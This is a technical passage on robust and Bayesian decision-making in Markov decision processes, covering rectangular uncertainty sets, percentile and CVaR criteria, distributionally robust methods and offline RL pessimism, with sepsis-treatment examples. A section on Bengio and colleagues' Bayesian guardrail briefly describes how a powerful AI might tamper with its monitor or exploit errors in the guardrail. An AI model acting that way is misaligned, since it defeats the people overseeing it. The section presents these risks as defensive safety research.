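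This difficulty doesn't arise in ordinary MDPs, because a policy can choose the action in each state independently. In the travelling example, the probabilities the adversary chooses in one town restrict its choices in the others, so no calculation that treats one state at a time can find the worst case.

### The two forms of rectangularity

*Rectangularity* gives the adversary the same freedom as the policy. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle is the set of points whose two coordinates vary independently, each within a range.

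Suilen and colleagues illustrate rectangularity with three unknown probabilities, x and y for two actions in the same state and z for an action in another state. If each can independently lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the set of possible values is *state–action rectangular*, or (s,a)-rectangular. If y must always be twice x but z is free, the set is only *s-rectangular*, because the adversary has to choose x and y together. If z must also equal x, the two states depend on each other and the set isn't rectangular.

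| Uncertainty set | Best robust policy | Calculation for each state in each round |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | A separate minimum for each action |
| s-rectangular and convex | May have to choose actions at random | A joint problem over all the state's actions |
| General | May need memory, and may depend on how likely each starting state is | No state-by-state method in general |

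(A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

For an s-rectangular set the Bellman equation changes. The designer picks a probability π(s, a) for each action, and the adversary responds to the whole mixture:

v(s) = max over π(s, ·) of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Mixing actions at random can help because errors in their estimates may offset each other. Grand-Clément shows that the policy has to mix at most one more action than there are independent directions in which the state's probabilities can vary. But random choice is awkward in practice, since a doctor may find it hard to explain to a patient that a random-number generator made part of the decision.

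Satia and Lave studied (s,a)-rectangular sets in 1973, before the term existed, and noticed the resemblance to the stochastic games that Shapley had introduced twenty years earlier. In such a game, two players' moves jointly determine what happens next. The match is close for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where the designer picks an action, the adversary then chooses a distribution over next states, and the two keep alternating. Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Iyengar in 2005, developed the theory and efficient algorithms for these sets. Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to s-rectangular sets in 2013 and named them.

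Rectangularity can make the worst case far too pessimistic. A sepsis patient's stay covers up to 18 four-hour blocks. Suppose a patient passes through 18 different states, and each state's estimate has a 2.5% chance of being as over-optimistic as the set allows. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 18 estimates are that bad is less than 1 in 10²⁸. The robust value is calculated as if they all were. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a hospital that failed to record deaths after transfer, they would all be in the same direction. The appropriate amount of caution therefore depends on how the errors are related, which a rectangular set cannot represent.

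Grand-Clément gives an example in which ignoring such a relation removes the whole guarantee. A process starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. Rewards in both states depend on the same unknown p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In A, the better action earns 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. In B, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble earns 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. A high p therefore lowers the expected reward in A but raises that of the gamble in B. Taking the better action in A and gambling half the time in B gives an overall expected reward of exactly 0.25 whatever p is. If the adversary could choose a different p for each state, the best guaranteed expected reward would be 0.

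### The robust solution of the three-state example

In the three-state example, action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. A policy's value is 4.74 times its probability of reaching that state. Based on the 20 records, plausible values of p range from about 0.34 to 0.74.

Always taking action 1 is worst when p is 0.34, and guarantees 1.62. Always taking action 2 is worst when p is 0.74, and guarantees 1.22. If the designer takes action 1 with probability x, the value is

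4.74 [ xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

When x is one half, p cancels out and the value is 2.37. No other policy can guarantee more, because p might be one half, and then every policy is worth 2.37. Tossing a coin is therefore the best robust policy, and it guarantees 46% more than action 1 does.

That gain depends on the two actions sharing the same p. If the designer instead lets the adversary pick p separately for each action, the adversary uses 0.34 for action 1 and 0.74 for action 2, and the coin toss guarantees only 1.42, the average of 1.62 and 1.22. The robust policy is then action 1, the same as the plug-in policy, and the caution only lowers its stated value from 2.61 to 1.62.

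Even with a shared p, mixing helps only if the adversary can't see the action before setting p. Suilen and colleagues point out that s-rectangular models assume this, often implicitly. An adversary who could see the action would set p to 0.34 after action 1 and to 0.74 after action 2, and mixing would again have no benefit.

If there were about 385 records and 55% of them led to the good state, the interval would lie entirely above one half. The robust policy would then be to take action 1 every time instead of hedging, even with a shared p. A robust policy can thus agree with the plug-in policy either because the data are sufficient or because the uncertainty set is too crude to allow a useful hedge.

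### Whether the adversary can change its mind

So far the adversary has chosen the probabilities once. A designer could also guard against probabilities that change from step to step, for instance because of a new drug or a new strain of bacteria.

Nilim and El Ghaoui compared fixed and changing probabilities. Assuming fixed probabilities makes it much easier to build statistically meaningful sets, but the resulting game seems hard to solve over a finite number of steps. If the probabilities may change, robust value iteration can solve the game. They therefore built the set as if the probabilities were fixed, then solved the game in which they may change, which can only make the guarantee more cautious. With discounting, the difference between the two games shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, and it is zero over an infinite horizon.

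Grand-Clément's notes from November 2026 connect this to rectangularity. If the adversary can choose new probabilities at each step after seeing the current state, it can use one member of the uncertainty set in this state and another in the next, so links between states no longer restrict it. Any uncertainty set then has the same effect as the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set. Rectangularity can therefore be a fair description of a world that keeps changing, even though it looks like a mathematical convenience.

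A policy can learn the probabilities only if they stay fixed. Suppose that p in the three-state example is known to be either 0 or 1. A policy without memory can't guarantee more than 2.37. A policy that chooses an action by coin toss on the first visit, sees where it leads, and from then on takes the action that leads to the good state is worth 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74. This set of values for p isn't convex, because it leaves out everything between 0 and 1. If p can also take any value in between, the guarantee falls back to 2.37 even for policies that learn, because at p = 0.5 there is nothing useful to learn.

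This result shows a weakness of judging policies only by their worst case. Consider a policy that tallies the outcomes and takes whichever action has the better record so far, tossing a coin for ties. When p is 0.5, it is worth 2.37, the same as permanent coin tossing. For any other p it is worth more than coin tossing, because the tally is more likely to favour the better action than the worse one. The robust criterion still ranks the two policies equally because their worst cases are the same, and a designer who solves the robust Bellman equation gets the coin-tossing policy, which never learns.

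### Ways past rectangularity

Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that allow for links between states but keep the problem solvable. Grand-Clément proves that s-rectangular sets are the only closed, convex sets that ensure a single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over starting states, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. The robust Bellman equation also gives the right answer for all rewards only if the set is s-rectangular. Any method that goes beyond rectangularity must therefore restrict the rewards or give the policy more information.

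*Factor models*, which Goyal and Grand-Clément studied, restrict the rewards. They assume that every row of the transition table is a mixture of a few underlying distributions:

P(s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, and the adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set. In a sepsis model, the factors might represent typical courses of the illness. With 20 factors and 750 states, the designer would estimate 15,000 probabilities instead of 14 million, and a change to one factor would affect many states at once.

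If rewards don't depend on the next state, the problem is as easy to solve as an (s,a)-rectangular one. Whichever state the patient is in, the adversary does the most harm by making each factor lead to next states of low value, so the same choice of factors is worst everywhere. The links between states therefore don't restrict the adversary or improve the guarantee. The designer would get the same guarantee if the adversary chose separately for every state and action from the distributions that the factors allow. Grand-Clément suggests that working with rectangular sets directly may be simpler. A factor model can still give better estimates, since each factor draws on records from many states and its uncertainty set can be smaller.

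If rewards depend on the next state, finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard even with one factor. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

A 2012 model known as "lightning does not strike twice" limits how many times the probabilities can depart from the nominal model along any one path. The policy can then depend on the number of departures so far as well as the current state, which restores a Bellman equation. But the designer must be able to tell when a departure has happened, and a single outcome seldom shows this. A patient who gets worse may have been unlucky under the nominal probabilities, or the probabilities may have changed.

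### Verification with interval models

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware developed much the same models because they wanted to prove statements such as "the system reaches its goal without a failure at least 90% of the time" when they knew the probabilities only as ranges. An MDP with a range for each transition probability is called an *interval MDP*. Suilen and colleagues trace robust MDPs back to such interval models in both verification and AI. They judge that the newer algorithms come mostly from AI and operations research, while the verification community has more mature software, including PRISM and Storm.

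To check such a statement, the tool ignores rewards and assigns a value of 1 to the goal states and 0 to states that cannot reach them. It then applies the Bellman equation without discounting until the values settle. Each state's final value is the probability of reaching the goal from there. Taking the minimum over the ranges gives a lower limit on the true probability, and taking the maximum gives an upper limit.

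Suppose a delivery robot has to complete ten stages, and its probability of failure at each stage is between 1% and 3%. Its chance of finishing is then between 74% and 90%. The tool can prove that the robot finishes at least 70% of the time and disprove a claim of 95%, but it can't settle a claim of 85%. The engineers then know, before the robot makes any deliveries, that they need narrower ranges, a better policy or a weaker requirement.

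When the ranges are estimated from data, the proof holds with the probability that all of them are correct at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 records give a 95% range of ±0.043 for one probability. A sepsis model with 750 states has 14 million such ranges. With 1,000 records for each combination of state and action, each range has to widen only to ±0.10 to give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. But ±0.10 is 100 times the estimate for a transition whose estimated probability is 0.001, and real hospital records contain far fewer than 1,000 observations per combination.

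The ranges are the assumption φ in the form of guarantee that Russell and colleagues described, and the data support them to a stated level of confidence. That confidence covers only estimation error. Faulty records or a change in conditions can put every true parameter value outside its range without widening any of the ranges.

### Scaling to deep networks

All of these methods work through a table of states and actions. Grand-Clément's notes cover only problems with finitely many of each, and the algorithms visit every state in every round. When the state is a camera image or a conversation, it hardly ever occurs twice, so the data usually contain one record of an exact state or none. Every formula for the size of an uncertainty set then gives a set too large to be useful.

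Designers of deep-learning systems can use an adversary without a table. For a robot trained in simulation, they can let the adversary vary a few physical quantities, such as friction or the weight of a load, and train the policy on the settings it handles worst. A change in friction then affects all states together, as it would in reality, so the uncertainty set isn't needlessly rectangular. But the adversary and the policy are both trained only approximately. The adversary may miss the worst setting, and the policy may not be the best response even to the settings the adversary finds, so the value measured in training is no longer a lower bound on the true value. The ranges for friction and weight are also usually chosen by judgement, without counts to support them.

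## The view that plausible parameters should be weighed

A robust policy is designed for the worst parameters in the uncertainty set, however improbable they are. In the sepsis example, 4 of the 40 patients given treatment A died, and the adversary raised the probability of death from 0.10 to 0.37. Based on those 40 records, a standard calculation gives a chance of roughly 1 in 20,000 that the true probability is that high. Critics of worst-case planning accept that the estimates are uncertain but argue that a decision should reflect how likely each possible value is.

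### Updating on counts

The calculation uses Bayesian statistics. The designer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how likely each parameter value seems before the designer sees the records. The designer then multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the records under that value, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*.

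For transition probabilities, designers often choose a *Dirichlet* prior, which has one positive number αᵢ for each next state i. Its density at a set of probabilities p is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(αᵢ − 1). A recorded transition to state i multiplies that product by another pᵢ, so updating simply adds the counts Cᵢ to the αᵢ. The posterior mean of each probability is

(αᵢ + Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + Cⱼ).

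Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give an example with three next states. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1), which makes every set of probabilities equally likely, and the records contain 3, 2 and 5 transitions to the three states. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (4, 3, 6), so the mean probabilities are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46, compared with plug-in estimates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The posterior also gives the uncertainty in each probability, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for the third.

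For the sepsis treatments, assume the values of the four possible next states are known, and give each state a prior count of 1. Treatment A then has an average value of 0.70, and treatment B, which has 400 records, has an average value of 0.65. The posterior probability that A is better is about 85%, yet the robust policy chose B.

### Averaging over the posterior

The simplest Bayesian rule picks the policy with the highest value averaged over the posterior. This makes a designer less overconfident, especially when records are few. If two patients received a treatment and both survived, the plug-in estimate of its survival rate is 100%, but the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 75%. When the prior is accurate, averaging also removes the optimizer's curse. The posterior mean is the right expectation for each option given the data, so it is still right for whichever option the designer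 then picks.

Averaging also favors policies that learn. In the three-state example, it ranks the policy that tallies outcomes above one that always tosses a coin, whereas the robust criterion could not rank it higher.

However, averaging over plausible parameters does not limit how bad the outcome can be. Suppose a hospital knows that one treatment saves 70% of patients, while another is equally likely to save 40% or 100%. Both save 70% on average. Among the next 1,000 patients, about 300 will die under the first treatment, but under the second either about 600 will die or none will. Treating more patients evens out individual luck but not this uncertainty, because the same unknown survival rate applies to all of them.

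In some models, averaging over plausible parameters is equivalent to the plug-in method with smoother estimates. In *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, Yu and Xu (2015) use a lemma that a policy's average value equals its value at the mean parameters if the parameters of different states are independent and no path visits the same state twice. The spread of the posterior then has no effect on which policy is chosen. In simulations, Russel and Petrik found that solving the model with mean probabilities gave estimates close to the best achievable value, but no meaningful assurance that the policy would achieve them.

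### Percentile optimisation

Delage and Mannor proposed a family of criteria between optimism and pessimism in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The designer chooses a small probability δ and looks for the policy with the highest value y that it will reach with probability at least 1 − δ:

max over π and y of y, such that Prob[ R(π, P) ≥ y | data ] ≥ 1 − δ.

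Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 gives the median, as Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. Designers commonly set δ to about 0.05. Financial analysts call y the *value at risk*. The probability here refers to uncertainty about the parameters, not to chance variation in any one patient's outcome. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) draw the same distinction in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*.

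In the three-state example with 20 records, a uniform prior gives a 33% chance that p is below one half. For any δ smaller than that, the best policy without memory is the coin toss, whose value doesn't depend on p. For a larger δ, up to one half, the best such policy is always to take action 1. A designer who gives up the coin toss as a hedge therefore has to accept a risk of disappointment of about 33%.

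Delage and Mannor found some versions of the problem efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. An easy case is one in which the designer knows the transition probabilities but has a normal distribution for the rewards, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let d list the discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's value is then normally distributed, and its lower percentile is

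dᵀμ − z √(dᵀΣd),

with z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. Maximising this is a *second-order cone programme*, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends the approach to rewards whose distribution is only partly known. Some descriptions of the distribution still lead to a second-order cone programme, while others add whole-number variables, which make the problem harder.

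When the transition probabilities are uncertain, percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general, so researchers approximate it with a robust MDP. If an uncertainty set contains the true probabilities with posterior probability 1 − δ, the robust value is a lower bound on y, though it may be far too low.

### Uncertainty sets fitted to the policy

Russel and Petrik show why that limit tends to be too low. A set that contains the true probabilities gives a reliable lower limit on the value of every policy, but the designer will use only one policy and needs a limit only for that one.

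Their three-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose only the third next state has any value. Under the posterior, its probability is at least 0.29 with 90% confidence. A 90% confidence L1 ball, built from the same ten records with the formula used for the sepsis treatments, has a radius of 0.90, which lets the adversary cut that state's probability from 0.50 to 0.05.

The values depend on the policy, which depends on the uncertainty set, so Russel and Petrik's algorithm handles this circularity by iterating. It starts from a guess at the values and uses samples from the posterior to find, for each state and action, a lower limit on the average value of the next state. It then builds the smallest ball that lets the adversary reach that limit, and solves the robust MDP. If the new solution's values need more protection than the ball gives, the algorithm adds them to its list of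 values, builds a ball that works for every item on the list, and solves the MDP again. This process may never end, so the program switches to an ordinary Bayesian region after 100 rounds.

The method allows the true value to fall below the stated limit 5% of the time. In a one-step test with five next states, Russel and Petrik found that the true value fell below the method's limit about 5% of the time, but never below the limit from ordinary confidence sets, which were too cautious. However, they drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the method used, an advantage no real designer has. In two complete MDPs, the true value never fell below the limits from the fitted sets either, so these sets were also more cautious than necessary.

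Behzadian and colleagues later changed the shape of the sets as well as their size. They proved that the loss from using a robust MDP depends much more on how far the set extends in the direction that changes the policy's value than on its total volume. They therefore gave errors in different next states different weights, which improved the guarantees in their experiments.

Both methods still treat each combination of state and action separately. To be 95% sure about all 18,750 combinations in the larger sepsis model, each limit can have only about a 1 in 375,000 chance of failing. Russel and Petrik drew 1,000 posterior samples per combination, which is far too few to estimate such a rare event. Behzadian and colleagues concede that the approach becomes impractical with many states and actions.

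### Conditional value at risk

A percentile doesn't depend on how bad the results beyond it are. Suppose a policy earns 100 with probability 90%, 20 with probability 8% and 0 with probability 2%. Its 5th percentile is 20, and would still be 20 if the worst result were −1,000. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of results. For α = 0.05 it is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 20)/0.05 = 12, and it would drop to −388 if the worst result were −1,000. For a reward Z, the general formula is

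CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of { w − E[ max(w − Z, 0) ] / α }.

With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible result. The criteria compare as follows when applied to the posterior for the two sepsis treatments.

| Criterion | Treatment A (40 records) | Treatment B (400 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Posterior average | 0.70 | 0.65 |
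| 10th percentile | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1st percentile | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Worst case in the 95% L1 ball | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The choice switches from A to B somewhere between the 10th percentile and the worst 5%. The records don't determine which row to use, because that depends on how much the designer cares about unlucky cases.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, applied CVaR to chance itself, meaning the random total cost of a single run through an MDP. They proved that limiting this risk also protects against errors in the model. Imagine an adversary who multiplies each transition probability by some factor, while keeping the probabilities out of each state summing to 1. The probability of a whole path is a product of transition probabilities, so it changes by the product of the factors along the path.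 Suppose that this product may not exceed 1/α on any path. The expected cost under the adversary is then

Σ P(path) δ(path) C(path),

where C is the cost of the path and δ is the product of the factors, which lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. The adversary does the most harm by giving the costliest paths the full factor of 1/α until they make up all of the probability. Those paths originally had a total probability of α, so the result is the average cost of the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR.

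The argument works only if the adversary can base each change on the whole path so far, although Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the current and next states. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and each tails adds a loss of 1. The average loss over the worst three-quarters of results is 1.33. An adversary who sees the first toss before altering the second can raise the expected loss to 1.33, but one who doesn't can raise it only to 1.17.

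With α = 0.05, the total distortion is at most 20-fold. Over the 18 four-hour blocks of a sepsis stay, the adversary could make a bad turn 18% more likely in every block, or twice as likely in four of them. A rectangular set has no such overall limit. However, multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so CVaR gives no protection against events that the nominal model rules out. The limit is also the same whether a probability was estimated from 4 records or 10,000.

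Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles. They planned routes on the original map, then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half. In 400 runs, the policy that minimised average cost failed more than 120 times, while a policy with α = 0.11 failed 5 times. The cost of its successful runs was about 4% higher. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, since a shifted obstacle can cause collisions in places where the original map allowed none. The cautious policy seems to have failed less often because it stayed farther from obstacles.

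Finding the best policy is harder than the 2015 work suggested. CVaR is easy to compute for a single decision, but the usual Bellman equation fails over many steps, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. Chow and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the current risk level to the state, and claimed that one run of value iteration would find the best policy for every α. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the method returns a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0.

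Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the method divides risk among the possible next states. The policy chooses its later actions according to one division, but once those actions are fixed, a different division may do more harm. The stated value can therefore be too high, though never too low. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and recommended training a separate policy for the level that matters. An older method avoids the problem by adding the running total of rewards to the state, but it must compute values over an unbounded range of totals. These findings do not affect the proof that links CVaR to model errors.

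### Distributionally robust optimisation

The methods described so far need a probability distribution, either over parameters or over paths. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, one of the modifications that Lam's theorem covers, needs only a set of distributions and optimises for the worst one.

A popular set is the *Wasserstein ball*, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving probability from one outcome to another takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between them, and the ball contains every distribution that can be reached from the data with at most ρ of work. Suppose a designer places the four next states in the sepsis example one unit apart, in the order discharged, stable, deteriorating, dead. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary does the most damage by moving all of the 0.20 from "deteriorating"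 to "dead", which lowers treatment A's value from 0.71 to 0.61. In an L1 ball, moving probability from "discharged" straight to "dead" counts no more than moving it between neighbouring states. The Wasserstein ball counts large misjudgements of a patient's condition more heavily than small ones, and it can include outcomes that never occurred in the records. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the adversary can worsen its average by at most Lρ, which limits the damage even when the exact worst case is hard to find.

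*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) applies the approach to the distribution of the parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The designer supplies nested sets of parameter values and a probability for each. In the three-state example, p might lie between 0.47 and 0.62 with probability at least 50%, between 0.34 and 0.74 with probability at least 95%, and between 0 and 1 with certainty. Many distributions fit these statements, but all have a mean between about 0.39 and 0.70. Always taking action 1 then has an average value of at least 1.85, compared with 1.62 if p were certain to be 0.34.

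That calculation depends only on the means, which keeps the problem manageable. Yu and Xu proved that the same reduction to an ordinary s-rectangular robust MDP works for sets that don't overlap and for limits on means and variances, as long as the parameters of different states are independent. Their method outperformed the plug-in, robust and earlier distributionally robust policies in simulations of machine replacement and path planning.

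### Regularisation as robustness

Machine-learning engineers may already be using robust optimisation without knowing it. A *support vector machine* sorts examples into two classes by drawing a boundary w·x + b = 0 between them, where x lists an example's measurements. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the loss on one example is max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is positive for examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Engineers usually add a penalty on the size of w to the total loss, because otherwise the classifier may fit chance patterns in the training data.

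Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to an adversary who moves the training examples. If the distances that the examples move add up to at most c, the worst total loss is

c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Moving one example by a distance t changes w·x by at most t‖w‖, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖. The adversary can achieve all of this by moving a single example that is already on the wrong side. For w = (3, 4) and c = 0.1, for instance, the extra loss is 0.5. The proof needs an example on the wrong side, so the theorem assumes that no boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

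This is close to the Wasserstein ball, since the adversary can move the data only a limited total distance. Xu and colleagues argue that limiting the total is essential. Earlier robust classifiers let every example move to its own worst position at once, which made them far too conservative, much like rectangular sets in an MDP. Xu and colleagues also suggest that engineers can use what they know about the noise to design the penalty, so that the adversary can move examples further along noisier measurements.

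### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed weighing hypotheses as a safety check on powerful AI. Before the AI acts, a *guardrail* estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the limit exceeds a threshold. The guardrail could serve as the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme.

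The guardrail considers several theories about the world, one of which is assumed to be true. Averaging their predictions may miss a danger that only the true theory predicts, while always using the most pessimistic theory would block too much. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an AI whose actions affect what it observes breaks the assumption of independence.

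A second theorem drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its limit is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this limit is valid at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

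For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 0.1%, 2% and 50% respectively. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.25%. With α = 0.05 the guardrail drops the third theory and its limit is 2%, but with α = 0.01 it keeps that theory and the limit rises to 50%.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times and exploded if a reward was too high. Because there were 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee required α to be below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but when α was close to 1 it rejected few and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment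 therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious limit to plain averaging, unless the designer wants the guarantee. The risk threshold must also be very low if the AI acts often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

The approach is more promising as a defense against tampering. One theory might define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the monitoring system records. The two make identical predictions until the monitoring fails, so no amount of data collected while it works can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories, and it can then block an attempt to tamper with the monitor if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

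All of this assumes that the list includes the true theory and gives it a prior probability above zero. If it doesn't, more independent data will only concentrate the posterior on the listed theories closest to the truth, which may wrongly predict that an action is safe. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute posteriors over realistic theories of the world. They suggest training a neural network to approximate them, but acknowledge that its errors could be dangerous and that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to build AI that predicts rather than acts and could serve as such a guardrail.

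### Where the prior comes from

Designers have to choose or estimate the prior, so it can be wrong too. With plenty of data the prior hardly matters, but then the plug-in estimates are good as well. The prior matters most when data are scarce, which is when designers need protection from bad estimates.

Even a prior that looks neutral can determine the result. In the larger sepsis model, a Dirichlet prior of 1 for each of the 750 possible next states counts as 750 imaginary records, so the roughly 16 real records for a typical treatment get only 2% of the weight in the posterior mean. With a prior of 1/750 for each state, which counts as one imaginary record, the real records get 94%. Designers can do better with a *hierarchical* model, which uses data from all the states to estimate what a typical state looks like, but this adds an assumption about how similar the states are. Russel and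 Petrik acknowledge that a suitable choice of prior can make the benefit of their method arbitrarily large or small.

One reply is to use several priors, find each decision's lowest average across them, and choose the decision for which that figure is highest. For the two sepsis treatments, a cautious doctor might replace the uniform prior with 20 imaginary patients, of whom 2 were discharged, 6 were stable, 6 deteriorated and 6 died. The average values are then 0.637 for treatment A and 0.642 for treatment B, so the choice switches to B. A designer who finds both priors reasonable would also choose B, because its lowest average across the two priors is higher than A's.

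Distributionally robust MDPs have the same structure, and Yu and Xu note that the ordinary robust MDP is a special case of them. It arises when the designer allows every distribution over an uncertainty set, because the least favourable one puts all its probability on the worst parameters. Allowing only one distribution gives ordinary Bayesian averaging. A set of priors therefore lets the designer choose a degree of caution between these extremes. But the designer still has to decide which priors to include, and with only 40 records of treatment A, adding or removing the cautious doctor's prior changes which treatment the patient gets.

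## The view that a system should keep to what its data cover

A Bayesian designer with few records has to rely on a prior, whereas researchers in *offline reinforcement learning* treat the shortage of data as a reason not to choose an action. They learn a policy from a fixed set of records, as in the sepsis work, and cannot try actions out first. Their central principle is *pessimism*, which means lowering each action's estimated value in proportion to how little data support it, then picking the action that still scores highest.

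### Why rarely tried actions look best

Suppose action A succeeded in half of 10,000 trials and action B in three of only four trials. The plug-in policy picks B because its average is higher, 0.75 against 0.50. But an action that succeeds only 40% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least three times in four trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) for n trials, which is 0.014 for A and 0.68 for B. A pessimistic policy subtracts these margins from the averages, which leaves about 0.49 for A and 0.07 for B, so it picks A.

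The mistake becomes almost certain when the records contain many rare actions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces it to choosing an action using the same data that produced the errors in the estimates. Consider a one-step decision in which the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. One action is truly worth 1 and has 1,000 records, while 20 others are worth nothing and have one record each. The highest of those 20 estimates averages 1.87, and the plug-in policy picks a worthless action 97% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal samples, and a million more records of the good action would not prevent it. Subtracting 2.82 standard errors from each estimate gives 95% confidence that no action is worth less than its lowered estimate. The policy then picks a worthless action about once in 500 times.

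Deep networks add a further problem. Many algorithms train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network learns only from recorded actions, but each update also uses its estimates for the actions that the new policy would take next. The policy is trained to favour actions with high estimates, so it drifts towards unrecorded actions that the network overrates. A system that learns by trial and error would take such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline system can't. In one test with recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot, a standard trial-and-error algorithm scored −1.9 and copying the recorded actions scored 107, on a scale where random behaviour scores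 0 and an expert 100.

### Lower confidence bounds

Jin and colleagues' method, *pessimistic value iteration*, applies the subtraction to decisions with a fixed number of steps, H. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h, it computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̂ₕ(s, a, s′) v̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Γₕ(s, a),

where r̂ and P̂ are the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, v̂ₕ₊₁ is the value already computed for the next step, and Γ is the penalty. It cuts off any result below zero or above the highest total reward still possible. The best action in each state becomes the policy, and that action's score becomes v̂ₕ(s) for use in the step before.

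The penalty must be large enough to exceed the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. Jin and colleagues prove that the policy then falls short of the best possible value by at most twice the total penalty that the *optimal* policy would incur on average.

The proof is short when there is only one step. Let μ be the true values, μ̂ the estimates, a\* the best action and â the chosen one. Then

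μ(a\*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a\*) − [μ̂(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ μ(a\*) − [μ̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*)] ≤ 2Γ(a\*).

The chosen action is worth at least its lowered estimate, no other action has a higher lowered estimate, and the estimate for a\* is off by at most Γ(a\*). The bound on the loss therefore doesn't depend on the penalties of the other actions. In the example with A and B, the loss is at most 0.027 if A is truly better. If B is better, the bound is 1.36, which guarantees nothing because success rates lie between 0 and 1.

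Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for the plug-in policy required many samples of every action in every state, while pessimism requires good data only on what a good policy does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states more generally that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they don't cover the optimal one. Pessimism suits hospital records, since doctors usually give sensible treatments and seldom bad ones.

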